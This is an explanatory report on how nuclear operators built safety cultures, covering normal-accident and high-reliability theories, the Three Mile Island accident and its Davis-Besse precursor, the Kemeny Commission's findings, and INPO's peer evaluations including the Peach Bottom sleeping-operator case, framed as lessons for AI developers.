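# How nuclear power and healthcare built safety cultures, and what AI developers can learn from them

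## What "safety culture" means, and two theories of how accidents happen

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to danger when other goals compete. Nuclear engineers coined the term after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and hospitals later adopted the idea. Researchers now ask what frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could learn from both industries.

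Written rules alone do not produce a safety culture. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers on which even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might review and criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. A second carrier could have the same rule in its manual but give a month of the worst duties to a sailor who stopped a launch for nothing. The next sailor to see a loose tool near an engine would then check whether someone more senior had noticed, and would probably wait.

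Because culture is hard to observe, researchers mostly measure safety climate, which is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in a questionnaire. A good score may not last. *A Comparative Review of Safety Cultures* (Patankar, Bigda-Peyton and colleagues, 2005) treats climate as short-term and culture as long-term, and counts a change as cultural only once it is unlikely to relapse. Most of the improvement programmes it reviewed seemed to stall within the first three to five years.

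### Errors, harms and warnings

An error is an action, or a failure to act, that departs from what the person intended or the task required. A harm is an injury or a loss. Either can occur without the other. A nurse who gives double the intended dose has made an error even if the patient is unharmed. A patient with no known allergy may react badly to a drug that the doctor chose correctly. In medicine, an injury caused by care rather than by the patient's illness is called an adverse event, whether or not it was preventable.

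A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable, and crews must set the engines that brake the cable to match each plane's weight and speed. A wrong setting that somebody corrects in time is a near miss. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a footnote that this was a "nonreportable" incident, so the Navy kept no record of how often it happened.

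A precursor event is a milder event that followed part of the same path as a later accident. Insulating foam had come off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece struck *Columbia* in 2003 and caused its loss. *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes how senior NASA managers dismissed the evidence of that strike by grouping it with the earlier ones, which they took as reassurance instead of as warnings.

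### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. This rapid emergency shutdown is called a scram. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and the rods cannot stop them from giving off heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. It falls to a little over 1 per cent after an hour and to roughly half of one per cent after a day. In a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, half of one per cent is still 15 megawatts, enough to boil off more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If the pumps fail or the water leaks away, the fuel can overheat and melt. So operators have to keep cooling the fuel after shutdown, and a fault in the cooling system can turn a routine shutdown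 into an emergency.

### Perrow: accidents that come with the design

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania prompted the first of the two theories. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that for some technologies, trying harder would not be enough to prevent catastrophe.

Perrow's argument rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the others, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex, but when confusion over rooms adds to confusion over exam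 dates, people usually have days to sort it out. In a reactor, two small faults may combine and run their course before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in a system with both properties. He called them normal accidents, meaning that they belong to the nature of the system, though they may be very rare.

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, such as a second pump or a backup alarm. Perrow distrusted redundancy because every addition gives the system more parts that can interact, and people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

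On this view, a better safety culture would reduce accidents caused by carelessness but not normal accidents. Perrow thought society should abandon existing nuclear plants. But he considered fewer accidents unpreventable than the theory's gloomy reputation suggests. In *Normal Accidents*, published in The Montreal Review after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, he defined a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the failures combine anyway. Of the three best-known reactor accidents, he ruled out Chernobyl and Fukushima. He also allowed that people at the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard, so that accident fits the definition awkwardly. Even on his account, then, a better safety culture could do a good deal to prevent serious reactor accidents.

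The evidence that accidents are inevitable is also weaker than the argument for it. Perrow sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that his sorting does not match the accident record. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident and commercial flying has a very low accident rate. Mining, which he placed fairly low, has a deadly history. Perrow conceded that he might have judged coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system failed, which would make the reasoning circular. Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling matter but reject the idea that they make accidents inevitable. They argue that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to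 make a plant, and can often remove a hazard instead of adding backups.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts looked for organizations where failure was surprisingly rare, and studied air traffic control, a California electricity grid and the Navy's aircraft carriers. The carriers seemed the least likely of these to be reliable, because almost the entire crew turned over every forty months or so and much of what people needed to know was not written down. Yet by April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had used its cables to stop aircraft in 250,000 landings. This took about a million separate settings of the cable engines, and the ship's records contained no case of a wrong setting that had led to the loss of an aircraft.

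Rochlin and colleagues attribute this to habits. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen in while crews set the engines for a landing. The experienced ones hardly followed the chatter but listened for anything that sounded wrong. The ship had a steep formal hierarchy, but officers planned the next day's flying by arguing it out, and asked a superior for a ruling only when they were stuck. Even turnover helped, because nearly everyone aboard was teaching, learning or both, and new arrivals questioned routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing.

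This became high-reliability research. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced its advice to five maxims, which *High reliability organizations* lists: watch for weak signals of trouble, avoid extreme simplification, stay close to operations, maintain resilience, and defer to expertise, which can mean deferring to someone junior. These researchers expect culture to prevent accidents even in hazardous work, provided that the organisation keeps funding it. The carrier study gives a small example of what happens when funding falls short. When one ship lost two weeks of its training period to budget savings, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

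Critics doubt that these organisations were the kind Perrow had in mind. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by splitting the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Similarly, a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Roberts classes an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reject this test, which almost any hazardous business still open would pass. The carrier researchers also watched only part of an organisation. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that flight operations are one of many tasks on a ship, and that the units in the original research did not necessarily represent the whole.

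The most important objection for would-be imitators is that their goals differ from those of a flight deck. A peacetime flight deck exists largely to launch and land aircraft safely, so putting safety first conflicts little with its other goals. A company that sells electricity, or a hospital with a queue of patients, has to sacrifice some of its other goals to put safety first.

### Reason: failures that lie in wait

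The psychologist James Reason was interested in where that trade-off gets made. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking by people at the controls, and do damage at once. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff that may do no damage for years, until something else triggers them. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, which was an active failure. Management had already created the latent failures by assigning too few crew and applying strong pressure to keep to a tight schedule.

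Reason's figures came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the private body through which American nuclear operators evaluate one another. Its analysts had found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events, and attributed 52 per cent of them to human performance. Of these human performance problems, 43 per cent were deficient procedures or documents and only 16 per cent were failures to follow procedures. Reason concluded that about 8 per cent of all the root causes originated with operators. A further 18 per cent of the human performance problems came from lack of knowledge or training, which Reason in effect attributes to the organisation. Counting those against operators as well would still leave them accounting for under a fifth of all root causes.

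He compared latent failures to germs that a body carries without falling ill. Every organisation has some, and the people at the top can introduce the most. They accumulate because managers see quick, clear results from spending on production, whereas the main result of spending on safety is that an accident doesn't happen, and nobody can be sure that it would have.

Reason thought culture could do a great deal to harm or improve safety. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argued that because culture reaches every part of an organisation, a bad one can open gaps in all the layers of defence at once. He was hopeful that managers could improve a bad culture. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) argued that shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do, so managers can work on what people do without first changing their values.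 But he never promised an end to accidents, and he warned that his own comparison would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent failures only after a disaster.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply research on past disasters to AI. They reject the idea that catastrophes such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were freak events, arguing that people knew of the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. This directly challenges Perrow, often convincingly. But investigators search the files of plants that failed, and plants that never had an accident may have similar warnings in their files.

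### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two main theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Patankar and colleagues reproduce his comparison, and the table below paraphrases most of it.

| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems | Preventable through good design and management |
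| Safety as a goal | Competes with other goals | Comes first |
| Redundancy | Often causes accidents, by hiding faults and encouraging risk | Lets unreliable parts make up a reliable whole |
| Decisions | Complexity calls for local control and tight coupling for central control | People on the spot should decide, so that they can respond quickly |
| Culture | Would need military discipline and isolation, which clash with democratic values | Leads front-line staff to respond in uniform and appropriate ways |
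| Learning from accidents | Denial and faulty reporting cripple it | Effective, with help from simulation |

In the table's row on culture, the pessimists' objection is partly political. They leave open whether a strict enough culture would prevent accidents, but argue that a free society should not want one.

Sagan then tested both theories against the American handling of nuclear weapons, where an accident would be catastrophic and the military was highly disciplined. In formerly classified archives he found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as a hidden history of "close calls", some from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He took them as evidence against the more optimistic theory. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same episodes could equally show how well defended the system was, since none of them ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

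More cases like this would not settle which theory is right. High-reliability researchers would expect a plant with a good culture to run for thirty years without a serious accident, but Perrow would not have been surprised by that record either, since normal accidents can be very rare. Hospitals are easier to learn from because they injure patients often enough for researchers to count the injuries before and after a change.

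## Three Mile Island, 1979: the accident and the finding about attitudes

The accident that taught American nuclear operators the most began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a plant on the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. In *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker calls it the most important event in half a century of US nuclear regulation. Metropolitan Edison ran the plant. The accident happened in Unit 2, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor that had been in commercial service for three months.

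### From a stopped pump to a melted core

Water at high pressure carried heat from the reactor core to two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser kept the reactor's own water from boiling. It held water with steam above, and operators used its water level to judge how full the reactor system was. A relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. If that valve failed to shut, operators could close a second one, the block valve, in the same pipe.

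The feedwater pumps stopped at about four in the morning, while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purified the feedwater. The turbine shut down almost at once. The steam generators could no longer take enough heat from the reactor's water, which expanded and pushed up the pressure. After three seconds the relief valve opened, and after eight the reactor scrammed. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended. The pressure soon fell, and the relief valve should have closed about thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

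The control room light for that valve went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve power to open. No instrument showed the valve's actual position. Metropolitan Edison had added the light the year before, after an incident with the valve.

The operators had many distractions. Backup pumps had started automatically to replace the lost feedwater, but somebody had left a valve closed on each of the two pipes, and no water got through for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

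After about two minutes, the falling pressure triggered the high-pressure injection pumps, which force fresh water into the reactor in an emergency. Left alone, the pumps would probably have prevented serious damage. Within three minutes the operators had switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its capacity.

They did this because the water level in the pressuriser was climbing fast. Their training had stressed that they must not let the pressuriser fill completely, or "go solid", because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure and might damage the pipes. A high level also suggested that the reactor had plenty of water, but this was wrong because the valve at the top of the pressuriser was open. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through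 the valve, so the level could keep rising while the reactor emptied. The control room had no instrument showing the water level in the reactor itself.

The drainpipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators knew that this valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to a hot pipe and did not recognize that the valve was open.

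A little over an hour into the accident, the main pumps that circulated the reactor's water began to shake violently because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators turned off two of the pumps to avoid wrecking them, and the other two less than half an hour later. The circulating mixture had kept the fuel fairly cool. Once it stopped moving, the steam separated from the water, and the top of the core was soon dry. The metal tubes around the fuel grew so hot that they reacted with the steam, which released hydrogen and more heat.

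Two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suggested closing the block valve. Closing it stopped the leak, but the core kept overheating, and almost another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency injection back up. The operators did not get a main pump running steadily again until that evening.

About half of the core melted, but nobody knew this until years later, when engineers got cameras and tools inside the reactor. Roughly 20 tonnes of molten material had run to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel but had not breached it.

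The building around the reactor contained most of the radioactive material. The material that escaped was mainly gas that does not linger in the body, and the average dose to the two million people living nearby was about 1 millirem, less than from a chest X-ray. Several studies found that the accident had a negligible effect on people's physical health but demoralised them, according to *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Two days after the accident began, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area. Many feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would explode, a possibility regulators had raised because of a mistake in their chemistry.

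### The same valve at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a similar accident had begun at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, near Toledo, Ohio. A false signal interrupted the feedwater, pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) catalogue of accident precursors gives the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut off the high-pressure injection, as the crew at Three Mile Island would later do. But they realised after about 20 minutes that the relief valve was open, and closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and suffered no damage.

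A Babcock & Wilcox engineer, Joseph Kelly, saw that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake. In November 1977 he wrote a memo proposing that the company tell its customers when they could safely stop the injection. A different department, Nuclear Services, handled training and procedures. Jack Devanney, an engineer and a fierce critic of how America regulates nuclear power, recounts in *A Little Background* that Frank Walters of Nuclear Services sent back a sarcastic reply saying that the operators had done the right thing. Devanney blames a turf war and a wilful failure to understand. Rivalry may have played a part, but Walters was also defending what the company taught, which was to keep the pressuriser from filling. Operators could hardly be expected to know better if the people who wrote the procedures believed this.

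Kelly's colleague Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling systems, tried again on 9 February 1978, thirteen months before the accident. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) explained that the high level at Davis-Besse had misled the operators. The system held a mixture of water and steam, and it kept losing water for 20 to 30 minutes after they stopped the injection, until the level collapsed and they had to restart it. Dunn thought it fortunate that the reactor had been new and at very low power. At full power, with fuel that had been in use longer, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that water would no longer have covered the core and that fuel might have been damaged.

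He also wrote a rule, which the company could have passed on, that operators should stop high-pressure injection in only two situations. The first was when the plant's separate low-pressure pumps had steadily supplied more water than the high-pressure pumps could for ten minutes. The second was when the pressure had returned to normal and the water leaving the core was no hotter than usual, and so could not be boiling. Neither condition was met at Three Mile Island when the operators cut the flow.

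Dunn called the matter very serious, asked for prompt action and copied the memo to ten colleagues. A week later, after talking to Nuclear Services, he sent a revised version of the rule. In August Don Hallman, the head of that department, asked Bruce Karrasch, one of the ten, to look into whether following the rule could make the system "go solid", or fill completely with water. By 28 March 1979 Babcock & Wilcox had not sent its customers new instructions, although nobody had shown that Dunn was wrong or decided to overrule him.

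The government also failed to warn the plants, although an NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators might misread the pressuriser in just this way. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers.

Citizens Environment Alliance's *Davis Besse Backgrounder*, by a campaign group opposed to the plant, cites a later NRC calculation that the 1977 event had a 7 per cent probability of core damage. That made it the fourth most dangerous event at any American nuclear plant between 1969 and 2005, a list headed by Three Mile Island. The estimate depends on a model and allows for other ways the event could have gone wrong, but a risk that high seems to have justified a letter to the manufacturer's customers.

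Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he describes learning about Three Mile Island from the news and recognising that the accident had started the same way as his own. He could not stop asking himself why the crew there did not know.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Jimmy Carter set up a commission within two weeks of the accident to investigate it. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other eleven members included a nuclear engineer, a sociologist, a trade union leader, the governor of Arizona and Anne Trunk, who lived near the plant. The Commission could compel witnesses to appear, and its staff took more than 150 sworn depositions. It reported at the end of October 1979.

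The members had expected to spend much of their time on equipment. They concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse, and that the main problems lay with people and organisations. They found problems beyond the control room, in how Metropolitan Edison managed the plant, in how Babcock & Wilcox handled what it knew, and throughout the NRC.

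The Commission used the word "mindset" for what these organisations had in common. Nuclear plants had run for years without any known injury to the public, and the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. People who held it had little reason to follow up a worrying memo. The Commission wanted them to assume instead that nuclear power is inherently dangerous, and to keep asking whether the existing safeguards were sufficient. It never used the phrase "safety culture", but this questioning attitude is much of what the phrase came to mean.

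The mindset also affected which accidents engineers studied. Regulators made designers prove that a plant could survive the sudden rupture of its largest pipes. Because such a break would empty the reactor too quickly for anything but automatic equipment to respond, engineers concentrated on that equipment. They tended to assume that a plant able to cope with the worst break could cope with a small one. But a small break unfolds over hours, which gives operators time to help or interfere. A relief valve stuck open amounts to a small break, and the operators had no procedures that clearly described this one and no practice in dealing with it. Babcock & Wilcox's training simulator could not reproduce what they saw that morning.

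Dunn's memo was the Commission's best example of a lack of "closure". People in the industry and the NRC often raised and even studied safety questions, but nobody had to resolve them and pass the answers on to those who needed them. NRC staff also had a habit of labeling problems that affected many plants "generic", which let them leave those problems unresolved while they went on licensing reactors.

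Lastly, the Commission thought that companies and regulators had come to treat compliance as if it were safety. The rules had grown so long and complicated that capable people focused on meeting them and could then feel that they had done their job. For example, everyone at the controls on the morning of the accident held a valid licence, but a candidate could fail the emergency procedures part of the NRC's licensing examination and still pass if the overall mark was high enough.

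### Why it rejected "operator error"

Time summed up the NRC's first investigation, completed in the summer of 1979, with the headline *Human error is to blame*. Metropolitan Edison was then showing visitors a film that blamed a combination of failed equipment, ambiguous instruments and the operators. Time found this explanation glib, but it was closer than the headline to the Commission's eventual account, although it left out the company's own management.

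The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it found that each of those actions had causes outside the control room. Training had taught the operators to fear a full pressuriser, their instruments were misleading, and the people who understood the danger had not told them about it. A new crew with the same training might well have done the same. The Commission concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was bound to happen eventually. Perrow also thought such accidents were inevitable, but he blamed the technology, while the Commission blamed arrangements that people could change.

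Kemeny later gave an example of how the training had gone wrong, which MIT Technology Review retells. A manufacturer's head of training proudly told the Commission about his most important improvement. He had found engineers giving many of the lectures, decided that nobody could understand them, and banned them from training operators. He had a point about the lectures, but his operators then learned which steps to follow from people who might not know why the steps worked. At Three Mile Island, those steps did not fit the situation the operators faced.

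Davis-Besse provides the strongest evidence for the Commission's view. Two crews, working for different companies, shut off the same pumps for the same reason, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Derivan also objects that the public remembers "operator error" when the operators had done what their instructors taught them. But his crew at Davis-Besse found the open valve in about 20 minutes, while the crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours. Skill or luck may explain some of that difference, but his reactor was also producing far less heat, so his crew had an easier problem and more time to solve it.

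The evidence about attitudes is weaker. The Commission closely studied one operating company, one manufacturer and one regulator, all after an accident, and had no safer company to compare them with. It acknowledged this limit by saying that its criticisms applied to the rest of the industry only to the extent that these companies were typical. Even so, the Dunn memo is hard to dismiss. An expert had described the danger in writing and proposed a remedy, and his employer had more than a year to act.

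### The Rogovin report and later critics

The NRC could not credibly investigate itself, so it also hired an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead an independent inquiry. His report, published in January 1980, likewise traced the accident to management more than to technology. GAO compared the investigations and found that they differed in depth but generally agreed. Rogovin was more specific about how close the plant had come to a worse accident. His team calculated that a large part of the fuel would have begun to melt if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, but much of it melted even with the valve closed.

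That discovery supports critics who think both inquiries overreacted. Devanney complains in *TMI Lessons* that Rogovin took for granted that such an accident must never happen again, and that Kemeny's commission did much the same, although this one had hurt nobody. On this view, the country learned to treat an expensive industrial failure as a catastrophe instead of noticing that the reactor vessel and the building had done their jobs. The argument has some force on public health but is less persuasive about how the companies behaved. Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox or Metropolitan Edison had known that the vessel would survive, and they were not relying on it when they left Dunn's warning unresolved.

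Devanney also complains that both reports were too lenient with the people responsible. This is a real difficulty with blaming a shared mindset, because nobody in particular has to answer for it. The Commission missed some misconduct that a general appeal for better attitudes would not have dealt with. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge, and no contest to six more, over false records of how fast the reactor system had been leaking in the months before the accident.

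### What the Commission asked for

The Commission judged that the NRC, as it stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Five NRC commissioners ran the agency, and during the accident it was often unclear who was in charge. Their chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the governor to blind men staggering around making decisions. Some of the agency's staff also kept the outlook of its predecessor, which had promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. The Commission proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, answerable to the president, and creating an independent committee to monitor the agency's work. It also wanted regulators to accredit the schools that trained operators, and to withhold new operating licences until the plant's state had an approved emergency plan.

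Carter did not go that far. He kept the five commissioners to set policy but gave the chairman much more power to manage the agency, and GAO endorsed this plan. Members of the President's Commission had disagreed about whether to seek a pause in building new plants, and their report did not call for one. The U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), the record of a hearing held the day after the report came out, lists a joint statement by six members and separate statements by five, including Kemeny.

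The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island believed that no regulator could make a plant safe by enforcing rules, so it said that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". It wanted these standards to cover management as well as machinery, and it wanted independent evaluators to check whether plants met them. The Commission suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry was then setting up, might do this work.

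Several other recommendations seem to address what happened to Dunn's memo. The industry should collect and analyse operating experience from every plant, and quickly send the results to whoever needed them, including operators abroad. Managers at the operating companies and their suppliers should set deadlines for resolving safety questions and penalise people who missed them. Each company should have a separate safety group reporting to senior management, so that a worried engineer would not have to depend on another department's goodwill.

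The Commission also wanted one organisation to be clearly accountable for each plant, from design to emergencies, and it wanted operating licences denied to companies that could not show they were competent to run a plant. It asked for clearer emergency procedures and for salaries high enough to attract good senior operators. These changes would cost money, and in most states a public commission decided which costs an electricity company could recover from its customers. If that commission refused to let the company recover the cost of a safety improvement, or took years to decide, the company had a reason to delay the work. Kemeny and his colleagues therefore asked the state commissions to consider safety when setting electricity prices.

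## How American nuclear operators began to inspect one another, 1979–1998

The industry began organising INPO before the President's Commission had reported, and founded it in Atlanta in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident. This was an odd thing for electricity companies to volunteer for, because most were regional monopolies that ran their plants as they thought best, subject to government inspectors. Staff from other companies would now watch their operators at work and grade what they saw.

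American nuclear operators began to inspect one another largely because they feared the consequences of one another's accidents. Before Three Mile Island, American reactors had run for a combined 400 years without a major accident, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former power company executive. Afterwards, companies cancelled about 100 planned plants. Slower growth in demand for electricity would have killed some of those anyway, but the accident had hurt companies that had nothing to do with Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the industry founded INPO on the premise that a company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them if a careless operator elsewhere turned the public against nuclear power.

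Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after the same predicament. He calls what the companies built "communitarian regulation". They agreed on what a responsible operator does, which he calls an industrial morality, and then used peer pressure to hold one another to it. The pressure worked because each company had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved. Rees was impressed by the results, and his book is still the main scholarly case for INPO.

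INPO also set out to improve how people ran the plants, which the government had been reluctant to do. The NRC had long held that it should regulate the plants and leave the management of people to the owners, who might otherwise stop thinking of safety as their own job. But Three Mile Island had been largely a failure of people and organisations. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, repeat a comparison from Rees's book, where an NRC spokesperson says that a careful driver can probably manage a badly designed car, while a poor driver can easily wreck a good one. INPO's first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

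Some members resisted INPO. Wallace's slides describe challenges to it during its first five years, which led senior executives to review the organisation. The executives gave it more authority and demanded more of its members.

### What an evaluation involved

INPO was evaluating plants by about 1981. The fullest public description of these evaluations is *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. The commission, working three decades later, considered INPO as a model for oil companies. A good deal of the chapter's information probably came from INPO itself, since World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's president and one of his predecessors, Zack Pate, testified to the commission.

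By then a team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 months to two years. The rest were visiting peers, who came for that one inspection and could not work for the company being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent, and then two weeks on site. Its members watched people work, put operators through simulated emergencies, and if possible saw the reactor start up or shut down. They did not use a checklist, because INPO wanted to discourage plants from treating safety as box-ticking.

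Some evaluators' field notes from a December 1985 visit to Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, have become public. They are among the papers that John Austin, president of the plant's owner, later sent to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988). Each sheet starts with an objective. On the sheet about how managers should monitor and assess what goes on in the plant, an evaluator recorded that INPO had already found managers too little involved in day-to-day supervision and coaching in 1984, a shortcoming that an NRC inspector would have had trouble writing up as a violation. INPO recommended that managers watch operations and maintenance often and make sure that somebody fixed any problems they found.

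After the visit, the team spent about a week writing its report and perhaps another going through it with INPO's president. INPO presented the findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, and the company replied in writing with what it planned to do. The report was confidential, but INPO circulated any lessons for other plants without naming the one inspected.

INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gave some plants a 5, labelled "marginal", in the 1980s, but by 2010 it had not done so for about twenty years. By then about 40 per cent of plants were graded 1, and 10 to 15 per cent were graded 3 or 4. INPO now monitors plants continuously and sorts them into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent are in the category that needs least, according to an interview with an INPO executive, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry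 growth* (Gallier, 2026).

INPO revealed the grades once a year, at a conference for the industry's leaders. Its president took the chief executives of all the nuclear companies, 26 of them by 2010, into a private room and told them how every plant had done. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the companies with a 1. A former head of nuclear operations compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. The chief executives could also offer to lend a struggling company some of their staff.

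If a plant kept performing poorly, INPO evaluated it sooner than usual and sent small teams between evaluations to check progress. INPO's president wrote to the company's chief executive. If that failed, INPO could go to the company's board of directors. It had no legal power to fine anyone or close a plant.

### Event reports, training and insurance

INPO's second job was to pass warnings on to other plants, which nobody had done with Bert Dunn's memo. Its analysts reviewed events at every plant, picked out those that could happen elsewhere, and sent reports on them to the whole industry. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) gives an example from February 1990, when INPO warned operators about a type of relief valve that several plants had set up wrongly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* points out that INPO also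 passed on ideas that had worked, which the NRC did not.

A warning is of little use if managers don't pass it on to operators. In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the rods that control the reactor. Similar mistakes had already happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them. Pate, then INPO's president, went to Philadelphia to complain to the company's leaders in person.

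Training was INPO's third job, and it is the part of INPO's work most directly tied to government regulation. The President's Commission had wanted the government to accredit operator training, but the industry took on the task through INPO. The NRC checks every year that the process is sound. According to Gallier's interview, a panel of five now decides whether to renew each company's accreditation, and three of the five must come from outside the electricity companies.

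Most owners insured their plants against damage, contamination and lost output with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they owned together. The insurer had access to INPO's assessments and charged less to cover plants with top grades. It also required the companies it insured to belong to INPO or show that they had arranged equally thorough oversight another way. As of the oil-spill commission's report, no company had tried the alternative.

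### The sleeping operators of Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric, was getting worse. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to correct people who fell short, partly because they expected somebody higher up to overrule them. A year later a new team judged standards at the plant "unacceptably low", and INPO gave it a 5. The company's leaders were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent a special letter to the chief executive, James Everett. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

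Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting a 5, although *Changing Business as Usual* describes that as a grade that triggers a shutdown.

A tip to the NRC stopped it. Late in 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running, as the other was already off for refuelling.

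Operators had been sleeping on duty. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the NRC heard of at least two occasions when three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once. In the company's own interviews, at least one person recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games, paper-ball fights and a radioactive-waste operator asleep on a table under a coat. The company told INPO that nearly every control room operator was alleged to have slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months.

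The oil-spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate himself, in a letter to the company's directors, credited the General Electric engineers. INPO had visited five months earlier and made roughly the right diagnosis, that operators had too little supervision. It had not caught anyone asleep, which is hard to do on a visit that everybody knows about.

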